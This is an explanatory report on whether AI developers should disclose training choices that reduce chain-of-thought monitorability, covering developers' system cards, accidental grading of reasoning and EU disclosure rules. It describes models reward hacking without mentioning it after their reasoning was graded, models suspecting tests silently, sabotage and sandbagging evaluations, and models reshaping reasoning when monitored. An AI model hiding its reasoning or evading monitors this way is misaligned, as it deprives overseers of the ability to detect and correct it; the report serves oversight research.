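# Should AI developers disclose training choices that they know make a model's reasoning harder to read?

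## Readable reasoning and the training choices that can reduce it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. The chain of thought can be a few lines for a simple query or many pages for a hard proof. Much of it reads like rough notes, in which the model tries one approach, finds that it fails, goes back, and checks a case. Developers and safety researchers read these notes, mostly with the help of other AI models, because the notes often show what a system is doing and why, sometimes before it acts.

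Some ways of building and training a model leave overseers less of its reasoning to read. A developer may still have good reason to choose them, because they can also make the model cheaper to run or better at its job. Should a developer that knows a choice has this effect have to disclose it? This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call that disclosure the most notable recent development in their field.

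### Why there is anything to read

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs all the text so far through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The last layer's output determines the next token, which the model adds to the text before repeating the process.

Models learn to write out long reasoning through reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Attempts that include useful reasoning tend to score better, so the model learns to write more of it.

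Writing out reasoning helps a model because of how information moves through a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems. Within one pass, information travels only upward through the layers. A result that appears near the top can get back to the bottom for further work only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. So a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must go through the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this the necessity to think out loud, and describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. They also note a weaker tendency for models to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, which they often do.

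None of this guarantees that people can understand the text. They usually can, because a model first learns to write by imitating human writing and the habit persists through later training. But Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle come to use ordinary words with meanings nobody else could decode.

The reader of a chain of thought is usually a monitor, an automated system that flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or have a person review it. Monitoring works surprisingly well, since models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that monitoring will miss harms that require no complex reasoning, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

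The monitor reads the raw text, but users often get a summary instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can lose the hedging and backtracking an overseer would want to see, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who complain that a model has become "harder to read" may mean any of three things, and conflating them causes much confusion.

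Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow the text of a model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or text in the wrong language, to 4, for text that the user can follow without help. A confused or mistaken chain of thought can still score 4, because the scale doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought in a language the user cannot read could have full coverage and no legibility.

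Faithfulness is how far a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Nobody can yet read a model's internal arithmetic as a line of reasoning, so researchers have to infer faithfulness from behaviour. Davies and Bearman list three ways the text can be unfaithful. The model may be writing a justification for an answer it has already settled on. It may need the extra tokens for computation that has little to do with the words in them. Or it may hide content in word choice and ordering, which is called steganography.

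*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with an added sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A is wrong. On a medical exam question, a model might pick C without that sentence and A with it, then write a paragraph on why the symptoms point to A that never mentions the colleagues. Any doctor could follow the paragraph, so it is legible, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer.

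Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and whether it is misbehaving, from its reasoning, its actions and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as depending on both the monitor and the model. It also depends on what the monitor is looking for. In the exam case, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could easily detect that the model is answering a medical question, but could not detect that peer opinion swayed it.

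Faithful reasoning text can still be too difficult for a monitor to follow, and a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's actions alone even when the text is misleading. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. This matters for disclosure because "harder to read" refers to legibility, while safety researchers mostly fear losing monitorability. A model can lose much of its monitorability while its prose stays clear.

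### Four kinds of training choice

Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its final result. On a mathematics problem, the developer compares the answer with the known one; on a programming task, the developer runs tests. The reward doesn't directly depend on the reasoning text, so if some clipped or peculiar usage leads to the right answer slightly more often than plain English does, training will reinforce it, even if it makes the reasoning harder to read. Korbak and colleagues expect this risk to grow as developers put more computing power into this stage, because text that humans wrote or rated then accounts for a smaller share of what shapes the model.

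Not rewarding or penalizing the reasoning is also the method's main advantage, because a model that gains nothing from pleasant-looking reasoning has no incentive to produce it. OpenAI compares the chain of thought under this kind of training to a "private space" where a model can think what it likes without punishment. If the model is going to cheat on a test, training hasn't taught it to leave the cheating out of its chain of thought.

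Around 2022, many safety researchers still preferred to reward the process, meaning the reasoning steps themselves. Ought (2022), a research group devoted to building systems this way, argued without qualification that it is better to supervise process than outcomes. A system that optimises an outcome measure may learn to game it, whereas a person who checks each step at least knows what they are approving. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) made a more qualified claim, that rewarding outcomes suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and rewarding the process suits most others. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised the possibility that process supervision would make models both more capable and more aligned.

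Several things changed people's minds about rewarding the reasoning process. Outcome-only training produced very capable models, so a developer that gave it up would fall behind. The models' reasoning was also mostly readable, despite critics' fears. Once there was a readable chain of thought to protect, researchers began to worry about how grading would affect it. The earlier preference for rewarding the process was never universal, though. Some researchers had always favoured rewarding outcomes, to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning text, and some still think rewarding the process is right for long tasks whose results are hard to judge.

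Grading the chain of thought means making the training reward depend on the reasoning text. A developer might reward valid steps or a certain style, or penalise offensive content. Suppose a model's reasoning sometimes mentions cheating, and the developer lowers the reward whenever it does. Mentions of cheating will fall, but the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The text may become easier to read but less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", though it allows that the safety benefits of supervising the process might sometimes outweigh the loss.

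Developers can also shape a model's reasoning by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two ways that rewards for the final output alone can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each token depends on those before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Korbak and colleagues add a third route, in which human raters see the chain of thought and let it influence their judgement of the output. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it never graded the chain of thought, even though its training had shaped it.

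Then there is pressure for shorter reasoning. Every token costs money and time, and a model that thinks for ten pages where two would do is expensive to serve. Lewis-Lim and colleagues set out three ways of applying the pressure. The bluntest is to cut the text off at a fixed limit before scoring it, which puts no pressure on a response already inside the limit. Another states a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it:

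reward = *c* − *α* · |*b* − *n*|

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the target length in tokens, *n* is the actual length, and *α* sets how much length matters. If the target is 1,000 tokens and *α* is 0.0003, a correct answer that takes 3,000 tokens earns 0.4 instead of 1. Spending those 2,000 extra tokens on checking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 60 percentage points. The remaining method compares several attempts at the same problem. It gives each correct attempt a bonus or a penalty based on where its length falls between the shortest and the longest, so an answer of the same length scores worse as the model's other answers get shorter.

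All of these formulas count tokens regardless of content, so it makes sense to keep length pressure separate from grading. The model may save tokens by cutting repetition, which is harmless, but it may also drop steps that a reader needs or compress them into a private shorthand.

The fourth kind of choice, the model's architecture, is made before training starts. Some architectures allow much more latent reasoning than the standard transformer does, meaning reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numerical states and never writes as text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs its input through some of its layers several times before producing a token, so it does more steps of computation per token. More radical designs feed the list of numbers from the last layer straight back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token, so long reasoning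 no longer has to be written as text. Davies and Bearman describe a spectrum, from architectures that need text for any reasoning beyond a single pass through the layers to architectures meant to reason without text.

Researchers have two ways of describing where a model falls on that spectrum. Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah formalised in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), is the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. No-CoT capability is what the model can do when testers prevent it from writing any chain of thought. A model that scores high on either might still write fluent, sensible notes, but there would be less reason to think that the important work happened in them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in *Will it become harder to oversee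 AI systems?* that if such architectures replace text-based reasoning, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

Making a model bigger also tends to make its reasoning slightly harder to read, since it does more computation for each token it writes. OpenAI points out that a developer can often get similar performance from a smaller model that writes more, though this costs more to run and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the capability or money a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable. Each of the four choices can be a way to avoid that loss.

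### What the developer did and what the tests showed

A developer can report a training choice, such as penalising long reasoning in the last stage of training, or the result that tests then showed, such as a monitor now missing one case of cheating in ten where it used to miss one in twenty. Nearly every disagreement about disclosure is about which of these a developer should report.

Opaque serial depth and monitorability cannot replace each other as measures. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the depth measure that anyone with the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment plan could determine before training begins. This makes it much more convenient than monitorability, which can only be tested on a trained model, and people can disagree about which tasks to use. But the depth measure ignores ordinary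 later training by design, even training that garbles the text, so a developer could truthfully report no change in depth and release a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

It is also hard to trace a result back to a training choice. A monitorability score might fall because of a length penalty, the model's scale, what OpenAI calls "spurious drift" during reinforcement learning, or a change in the monitor. The word "know" in the question could therefore mean that a developer knows what it did, what any tests showed, or that a particular choice caused a decline. To know the last of these, a developer would normally need to compare models that differ in that choice and little else, and such models are expensive to train at the frontier.

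Rivals can also learn more from a design than from a score, which is a large part of why the same developer might readily publish its scores but guard its designs.

### Who would tell what to whom

Developers already publish documents that could include this information. A system card is the safety and evaluation report a developer publishes with a model. It grew out of the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, proposed model cards as a standard document for comparing models on ethics and fairness as well as performance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Since the system card concerns a particular model and the framework applies across models, it makes sense to report a fact about one training run in the card and to put any promise to report such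 facts in future in the framework.

The question concerns the few companies that train frontier models. Their disclosures could range from a statement that they made one of the four choices, to a rough figure such as opaque serial depth, to the full design or the exact reward. Publishing the chains of thought themselves is a separate proposal. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend it, because public scrutiny could push developers to grade the text until it looked respectable.

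Developers could disclose their training choices to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator under an agreement. Davies and Bearman want test scores in system cards, but would share raw reasoning and architectural details only with qualified third parties such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers.

Timing may matter as much as any of this. A developer could report a choice before training, when somebody might still object, or at release, when it can include test results. Models can also pose risks before release, since companies use some internally that they have not released and may never release. Redwood Research, the safety research organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, proposes that third parties verify reports covering all of a company's near-frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public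 ones of six months earlier, including research prototypes that are never used outside the company.

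## What developers now report in system cards and safety frameworks

The July 2025 joint paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and from universities, non-profit groups and UK AISI. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. It is still a good standard for judging what developers now publish, because many of the 41 worked at the companies that would have to meet its requests.

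"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that frontier developers agree on standard tests of monitorability, run them periodically, and publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations. A developer could stop doing this if the tests proved useless for safety in its case. The paper also recommends that developers weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell partway through training, a developer might prefer to use an earlier saved version.

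Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer might consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought and, if it deploys the model, document that decision in the system card. This is the closest they came to asking developers to disclose a training choice, and they offered it only as an example of good practice. It doesn't clearly apply to a design such as recurrent depth, which may leave a monitorable chain of thought in place while the model relies on it less. They discussed length penalties and grading as threats to monitorability, but did not ask developers to disclose either. They also accepted that a developer might knowingly give up a little monitorability, for example if rewarding the reasoning process made a model much better aligned.

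The Frontier Model Forum turned much of this into industry norms in January 2026. It says developers should publish monitorability results in model cards "as appropriate", once standard tests exist. It also says that, all else equal, they should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability (the study of models' internal computation) offers similar insight. Its example is a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

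The norm applies only when all else is equal, which is rarely the case, so a developer that adopts a less readable architecture can say that the benefits outweighed the norm. The Forum does not ask the developer to announce this trade-off, so it leaves out the 2025 suggestion about documenting the decision.

### Test results

OpenAI has made the most specific promise to publish monitorability scores. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) commits the company to reporting them in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. OpenAI also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which gives outsiders a series to compare new models against. The promise holds as long as monitorability "remains an important layer in our AGI safety strategy". OpenAI decides whether that is still true, so it could stop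 reporting the scores when outsiders most want to see them.

So far OpenAI has kept its word even when the results were bad. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's reduced monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch.

OpenAI's main measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent ones.

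This score can change for reasons unrelated to the model. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers run the same problem 30 times with an addition that should change the model's behaviour and 30 times without it. They keep the problems where the behaviour became more common and check whether the monitor detected the change. Even if the addition has no effect, the behaviour will become more common by chance in roughly half of the problems, and the monitor's score will fall because it did not detect an effect that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues found that this had produced an apparent fall in monitorability late in a frontier training run, on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They now use 18 of each 30 runs to select problems and the other 12 to compute the score. With this correction, too few problems qualified for them to report the late results.

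OpenAI has released most of the datasets and the scoring code, partly so that other developers can report the same measure. The other two leading developers mostly use their own measures.

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They found that Anthropic reports on legibility, on faithfulness, and on how well monitors catch models trying to evade them. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed. Its automated audits of model behaviour also include a score for unfaithful thinking, which still appears consistently, but less in its more powerful models.

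Anthropic has also looked for reasoning that its models do not write down. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, its interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without writing that it did, according to *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. A score based only on the chain of thought would not have counted these cases.

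Google DeepMind published its newest results in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026). Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind calls this model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" but says its reasoning is still legible and informative. In the report, Google DeepMind scores legibility on the 0-to-4 scale and compares monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, but it doesn't systematically report tests of faithfulness.

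All three companies now also report controllability, which is how well a model can reshape its reasoning text when it knows that someone is monitoring it. Controllability rose substantially in GPT-6 Astra and slightly in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon scored no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. That comparison offers limited reassurance because Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Nobody knew this when Google released that model, because the test did not yet exist.

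Developers have published a fair number of results, including unfavourable ones, but the results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman found that the companies define legibility and faithfulness differently, use different tasks, and rely mainly on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Their audit ended before Anthropic released its newest models, which the company announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

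### Whether developers grade the reasoning

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that only one of four big developers, OpenAI, had said whether it trained against the chain of thought. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not. Greenblatt found Anthropic's omission the most striking because its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise very thorough and included a section on faithfulness. He took the omission as some evidence that Anthropic was grading the reasoning and didn't want to say so, but allowed that the company might not have thought to mention it.

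Greenblatt accepted that some versions of grading might be harmless and that others might be worth the downsides. Because the effects depend so much on the details, he wanted developers to publish enough for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. If that would reveal too much, developers could show the details to an independent evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, which would publish its verdict.

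He thought OpenAI's statements fell short of this too. The company had assured METR that no direct training pressure had pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Another researcher objected to such wording because a developer could adopt a new safety technique that puts pressure on the reasoning, never study the side effects, and still truthfully say that it knew of no pressure to obfuscate.

Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 that it did not train on the chain of thought, but left this out of its card for Claude Opus 4.5. On December 5, 2025, it added a paragraph to the Opus card clarifying that it had again not done so (Anthropic, 2025). The correction was easy to make, but because the statement was voluntary, it depended on somebody noticing the omission.

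Google DeepMind has since published an estimate of the effect of grading, which is more useful than a yes or no. The estimate, in its Gemini 4 Argon report, comes from a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. In the results Cheng quotes, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26% over the course of training, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

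In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the grading probably caused the drop. A monitor that relied on these admissions would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. The run was small, so the figures may not carry over to a production model, but details like these let outsiders judge why a disclosure about grading matters.

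Much less information is available about other developers. Davies and Bearman audited only the three companies above. A Meta researcher helped write the 2025 joint paper, but we can't infer from that how Meta trains its models. Among Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek was unusually open in its January 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model. The company reported that it rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language and accepted slightly worse performance in return. It deliberately graded the chain of thought to make the reasoning easier to read.

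### Grading by accident

A developer can have a policy against grading the chain of thought and still do it by mistake. The graders in reinforcement learning are often AI models that read a record of an attempt and score it. If somebody sets up a training task so that this record includes the chain of thought, the grader may reward or punish what it reads there. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that they made this mistake when training models they had already released.

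Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases in which graders saw a model's reasoning during training. This happened with Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid it. With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic reported that error in the Opus 4.6 system card.

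The largest incident was discovered with Claude Mythos Preview. An error let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). Anthropic traced the error to three kinds of task: operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 unnoticed.

In April 2026, alongside the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic published an Alignment Risk Update disclosing the error that affected roughly one episode in twelve. This was prompt for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. The Opus 4.6 card reported an error in fewer than one sample in ten thousand but not the one disclosed in April, which Anthropic had not yet found.

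Redwood Research thinks the problem should have been found sooner. Its researchers suggest checking 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. With 8% of episodes affected, such a sample would include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time, but it would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier, smaller error. They estimate that it would have taken a few hours to notice the larger error and a couple of weeks to build a process for catching most such errors before training. They guess that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

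Redwood Research says the exposure significantly lowers its confidence in the reasoning of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had not relied much on monitorability in arguing that the model was safe, so the error damaged that argument less than it might have damaged others. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but that these accidents are not the main reason. He puts more weight on Claude's tendency not to separate its thinking clearly from its answer, which would let training on answers shape the reasoning too.

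In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then discovered that several of its models had been affected, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found them by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect automatically when graders could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories, or complete records of an attempt.

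OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) assesses the evidence. All of this happened after Anthropic's April report, by which time GPT-5.4 Thinking, which dates from early March, had been in use for weeks.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Its researchers found no measurable difference in the rewards when graders could see the reasoning, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

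Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that these tests may have missed a narrow effect. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 in every million trajectories (the review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of a misplaced decimal). The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, while its reasoning stayed as informative as before on everything OpenAI tested.

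The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had suppressed something of this kind. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that the model had bad goals, and the reasoning of later models that learn from its outputs might also lack that evidence.

A small share of a very large training run can also be a lot of training. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed an effect in 1% of cases. If the run involved ten trillion tokens (a guess), 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That may well be more training than in almost all published research on how quickly this kind of pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI also ran experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models, and saw no substantial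 changes in the properties it examined. But a model's willingness to mention bad goals might change faster than those properties.

OpenAI has not disclosed how large the run was because the figure is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called the run's size the most important fact missing from the company's account. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's other main questions before publishing. Even so, the reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

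Google DeepMind's experiment is consistent with OpenAI's conclusion. The pressure in Google DeepMind's run was strong enough to change what the model wrote about its hacking, whereas OpenAI's graders seem to have made little or no use of the reasoning they could see. Readers couldn't tell these two cases apart if developers disclosed only that graders saw the chain of thought. To be useful, a disclosure also has to include how often graders saw it and whether that changed the rewards.

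### Architecture

Developers publish much less about architecture. In 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* identified the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token through only some of the model's parameters to save computation. The Frontier Model Forum counts these among the standard designs that cannot reason at length without a chain of thought. But a looped transformer could also use a mixture of experts, so readers cannot tell from this description whether a model has recurrent depth. The short section on training in the GPT-6 Astra card does not name even the general class of architecture.

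Anthropic has offered to share architectural information with outside evaluators instead of the public. Davies and Bearman quote its October 2026 statement that it would "generally seek" to do so when the information is "highly relevant" to assessing risk. Anthropic added that such information carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Google DeepMind has said that it may give outside parties raw reasoning to help them estimate a model's hidden capabilities, if a particular safety question justifies it. Both companies decide for themselves whether to share the information.

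### Safety frameworks

A safety framework could turn these voluntary practices into rules, for example by requiring a developer to act or notify someone when monitorability falls below a set level. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, even for use inside the company, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI describes the fall in monitorability in the overview of the GPT-6 Astra card as a trend it takes seriously and is still investigating, but doesn't tie it to any threshold. Its promise to keep publishing scores appeared in a blog post.

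Google DeepMind has come closer to setting a trigger. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of the chain of thought as an initial safeguard against deceptive models, and added that further measures might be warranted once a model could scheme effectively in ways that nobody could monitor. That clause covers what the developer should do about the risk but doesn't mention telling anyone. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that if its researchers lost monitorability, they would probably rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model is trying to get around them. This contingency plan is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much monitorability would have to be lost before it took effect.

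Anthropic publishes some of its highest priorities in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Cheng observes that the roadmap currently has no goal for alignment, the area where a commitment on monitorability would most naturally belong.

Public disclosure of training choices is patchy, and most of it concerns grading. All three leading developers say they use reinforcement learning, but they don't say how much of it rewards outcomes alone. Of these choices, they seem to discuss pressure for shorter reasoning the least.

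| Training choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | General terms only | General terms only | General terms only |
| Grading the chain of thought | Policy of avoiding strong direct pressure; accidental grading, with the share affected | Policy of not doing so; accidental grading, with the share affected | Measured effect in a small run outside production |
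| Pressure for shorter reasoning | None known | None known | None known |
| Architecture | Not named in the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card | None known in public; conditional offer to evaluators | General class, for Gemini 2.5 |

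## What current law makes developers disclose

A developer that leaves its architecture out of a system card may still have to describe it to a regulator. The European Union requires developers to keep records of their main design choices. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice under which they should report a less readable chain of thought to the authorities. American state laws deal mainly with safety policies and accidents, so a developer can comply with them without describing how it trained its model. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell the public that a training choice made its model's reasoning harder to read.

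### Europe's record of design choices

The EU's AI Act requires every developer, or "provider", of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. General-purpose models include all the frontier language models. *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the architecture, the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

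This wording is broad enough to cover all four kinds of training choice. Recurrent depth is part of the architecture. Rewarding outcomes alone, penalising length and grading the chain of thought all help determine what a model is optimised for. Accidental grading fits less well because nobody chose it, but a provider that knew about it would struggle to defend leaving it out of an account of its training methods.

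However, the annex requires providers to give the reasons behind a choice and doesn't mention side effects. A provider could truthfully write that it looped the model's layers to cut serving costs, and stop there. The annex also limits the detail to what suits "the size and risk profile of the model". That should mean more detail for a frontier model, but a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about how much more.

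Providers don't have to file or publish this documentation. They keep it ready in case a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they do have to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but this wouldn't reveal a length penalty or a looped architecture.

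Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that providers don't have to disclose their safety decisions as decisions, such as what they count as a conclusive test or when they stop testing. Annex XI does cover the decision to use recurrent depth, but probably not a decision to stop investigating why monitorability fell.

### The Model Report

Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

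The code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it and Meta has not. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that matters most for monitorability. Meta has the same duties under the Act but can meet them another way, so it doesn't have to file the report the code prescribes.

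That report is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. It must describe, at a high level, the model's architecture and training method and how they differ from those of the provider's other models. A company that moved from a standard transformer to a looped one would therefore have to mention the change, even if other companies had used looped transformers for years.

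The code also comes close to mentioning training choices that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Signatories must give the AI Office whatever information it needs to understand whether a model materially changes the systemic risk landscape. One of the code's examples is information about how well safety measures work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Another is a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves capabilities or efficiency.

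Constantin (2026) wrote in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the code requires providers to file with the AI Office the monitorability reporting that the 2025 joint paper requested. This is mostly right, but a provider might try to avoid the duty in two ways. It could argue that the change isn't material because its case for the model's safety never relied on reading the chain of thought. Or it could argue that the example concerns legibility, and its model still writes clear prose even though monitors catch less.

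The second argument is weak because the example illustrates a broader duty to report on whether safety measures work, and signatories are meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose. The first argument is better, especially for a company that relies mainly on other safeguards. But such a company would still have to submit all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and tests of whether a monitor can catch sabotage would be hard to exclude.

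Signatories must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. The code's example is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes future instances harder to identify. Grading the chain of thought raises a very similar problem, so a provider that, as a safety measure, penalised its model for mentioning cheating should tell the AI Office that the model may now cheat without mentioning it.

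A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must send an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes the information on material changes. The provider could leave its general description of the architecture for the full report, but it would have to disclose in the interim version that its model's reasoning had become less legible.

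The code doesn't require a provider to establish that the architecture caused the decline. The report might describe recurrent depth in one chapter and give worse monitoring results in another, leaving the AI Office to work out whether they were connected. The AI Office can ask for more, since signatories must keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years and provide it on request, along with a record of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment. The record of key decisions addresses much of Martino Lena's complaint, provided that the AI Office knows what to ask about.

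### What the public would learn

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential under the Act. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the risk assessment results and safety measures only at a high level, so the provider could omit both the architecture and how much monitorability fell.

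A provider can skip the summary if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. But it cannot use this exemption if it knows of an architectural difference that could foreseeably make the risks materially worse. A provider that knew its new architecture had weakened monitoring would find it hard to claim.

Outside evaluators are another possible source of information. Unless a model qualifies for the exemption, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to it after release, including to any chains of thought. The evaluators may publish what they find, and the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. They might well discover that the reasoning had become less informative, but it would be much harder for them to find out why, because the code doesn't entitle them to the model's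 design.

### Incidents and later changes

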